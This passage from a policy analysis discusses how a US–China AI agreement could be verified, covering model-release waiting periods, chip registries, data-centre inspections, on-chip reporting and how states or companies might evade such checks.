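An agreement could solve this by requiring a waiting period before developers publish a model's weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service for eleven days before the planned release of its weights, and the British and American institutes completed a preliminary assessment in that time. If developers had to wait, say, 60 days and give foreign testers proper access, other states could examine a model without visiting a Chinese data centre. Somebody would still need the power to delay the release if the testers found something alarming.

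A waiting period addresses the main misuse danger, but it can't reveal models a company keeps to itself. Most proposals for checking promises about training or internal use rely on monitoring chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them for weeks.

### Counting chips

With a *chip registry* like the one in Belfield's plan, inspectors could visit a few sites and compare the chips there with the records. If a company had bought 10,000 chips and could show only 9,000, it would have to explain the missing 1,000. The registry would reveal smuggling and hidden stockpiles, but not what anyone was doing with the chips.

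Without Beijing's help, foreign suppliers can build such a registry only for chips they sell legally. By the earlier estimates, China had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, including about 660,000 that were smuggled in, and Huawei was due to make another 880,000 in 2026. More than half of this total of about 2.9 million would be missing from the records of legal foreign sales. The estimates are very rough, but Huawei's growing output will increase the missing share.

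China could register its own chips fairly easily, since so few companies make them. Other governments would then depend on Chinese records, unless inspectors could count the wafers entering SMIC's factories and the chips coming out. Because China now makes its own chips, outsiders can no longer build a registry without its consent.

### Inspecting data centres

Satellites and electricity records can help to find large data centres. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a cluster of 100,000 draws about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would have needed only about 3 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use.

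Large sites that use Chinese chips are somewhat easier to find, because Huawei's biggest systems use more than twice as much electricity per calculation as comparable Nvidia ones. Inspectors would lose this advantage as Huawei's systems became more efficient.

Once inside, inspectors would have to establish what the chips had been doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's account of a training run:

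1. The developer keeps the training data, the code and copies of the model saved at regular intervals.
2. The inspector picks a few short stretches of the run at random.
3. The inspector repeats each stretch on a trusted computer, starting from one saved copy.
4. The result should closely match the next saved copy. If the developer invented the record, it probably won't.

An inspector could check a developer's records of a training run by repeating a few stretches of it, which takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. This could show how large the run was and what data went into it, which would catch a developer that falsely claimed to have filtered out hacking material. But the inspector would need access to the data, the code and the weights, which are a company's most valuable secrets. The two sides might run the check in a sealed facility that reports only whether the results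 match the records, but both would have to trust the equipment in it.

This method works with any make of chip, so China's move to domestic hardware would affect it least. But it only works on runs that the inspectors know about.

### Chips that report on themselves

Chips could also supply some of the evidence. Shavit suggested that each chip should occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it is working on. Inspectors could later compare these records with the runs that developers had declared.

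They would not need to examine every chip. If a secret run used a share *f* of a country's chips, and inspectors read the records of *n* chips picked at random, the chance of finding at least one from the secret run is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a secret run used 1% of the chips, inspectors who checked a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of catching it. A run like V3's would use only about 0.1% of China's chips, so inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

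This calculation assumes that every chip keeps accurate records and could be included in the sample. If a developer used only Huawei chips that store no records, the inspectors could read the records of every Nvidia chip in China and find no trace of the run.

On-chip reporting could also reveal a chip's rough location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded request and times the response. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip registered in Singapore couldn't respond to a server there that quickly from Beijing. The test can detect smuggled chips, but it doesn't show what a chip in its proper place is doing.

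These functions depend heavily on the manufacturer. Washington could require Nvidia to build them into new chips, though not into chips already sold, and it has no such power over Huawei. Even if Beijing ordered Huawei to add them, foreign engineers would have to examine the design to confirm that the chips couldn't send false reports.

| Method | What it could reveal | Effect of Chinese-made chips |
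|---|---|---|
| Registry | Smuggled or missing chips | Foreign sales records cover a shrinking share |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared large sites, false training records | Little effect if inspectors have access |
| On-chip reporting | Undeclared runs, a chip's rough location | Needs Huawei's cooperation and outside checks of its designs |

All three methods get weaker as training becomes more efficient, because a model of a given ability needs fewer chips, which are easier to hide. A developer might also split its work into several runs that each stay below the reporting limit, then combine the resulting models. Or it could improve a modest model's results by letting it work longer on each problem. Monitoring would work best for the newest abilities, and only for a few years each.

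### Whose inspectors?

Beijing might object to foreign reporting functions in chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The worry has some basis, because any chip that reports to an American server could in principle report other things too. It also gives China another reason to prefer domestic chips.

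China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies either. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees while a developer trains a model. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no Chinese rule gives independent evaluators a continuing role during development. Each country might find it easier to have its own officials inspect its own AI companies and then exchange results with the other, though each would have to trust the other's officials.

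The United States would be just as reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. Amodei's plan is only a proposal, and American law doesn't give such access even to domestic evaluators. American companies also fear that China will steal their weights, so they would not welcome a team that included Chinese inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons, partly to protect its companies' secrets, and the secrets it has to protect in AI are more valuable.

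Nuclear inspections offer a limited precedent. Since 1989 China has let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its civilian nuclear facilities, working with Chinese regulators who answer to the state. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China decides which facilities to offer. A similar arrangement for AI would build experience and some trust, but a government could leave its most worrying data centre off the list.

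### Evasion inside China

Beijing could also sign an agreement sincerely and find that others in China didn't comply, as apparently happened with CFC-11.

Local governments are likely to be one obstacle to enforcement. Their officials are promoted partly for attracting investment and producing growth, and a leading AI company brings a city both, along with prestige. Officials might warn such a company before an inspection, delay the visit or accept a doubtful safety report. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local authorities in some industrial regions under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment. Enforcement improved after the central government sent inspection teams that didn't depend on the local authorities. The problem isn't unique to China, since American states compete for data centres too, but independent courts and newspapers make it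 harder to hide there.

Companies could cheat without any official's help. Margins in Chinese technology are thin and competition is fierce, so a developer gains a lot by releasing a model a month early. Companies' own safety committees may not stop them. In 2023 security researchers found that the shopping app Pinduoduo had exploited flaws in Android phones to get at users' data. If a company is willing to attack its customers' phones for commercial advantage, such a committee would probably not stop it from under-reporting a training run.

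Chinese regulators also couldn't easily act against the leadership's wishes. They can be forceful when the leadership wants them to be, as in November 2020, when they stopped the payments company Ant Group's huge share sale two days before trading was due to start. But they often enforce rules in campaigns that ease off when priorities change. A treaty that required regulators to be independent of politics would require something China's system doesn't have.

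It would be more realistic to require competent inspectors from the central government and evidence that foreigners can check. The Communist Party also has committees inside many technology companies and research institutes, which could report violations if the leadership told them to take safety seriously. A draft AI law written by experts includes protection for whistleblowers, which could also help because engineers could reveal a secret training run that satellites miss.

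None of this would help if Beijing decided to leave the agreement. As long as China needs foreign chips, an offer like Belfield's gives it something to lose by cheating. Once Huawei can supply enough good chips, that incentive largely disappears, and registries and on-chip reports become less useful. On current forecasts this is still some years away, so other states have more to offer in a negotiation now than they will later.
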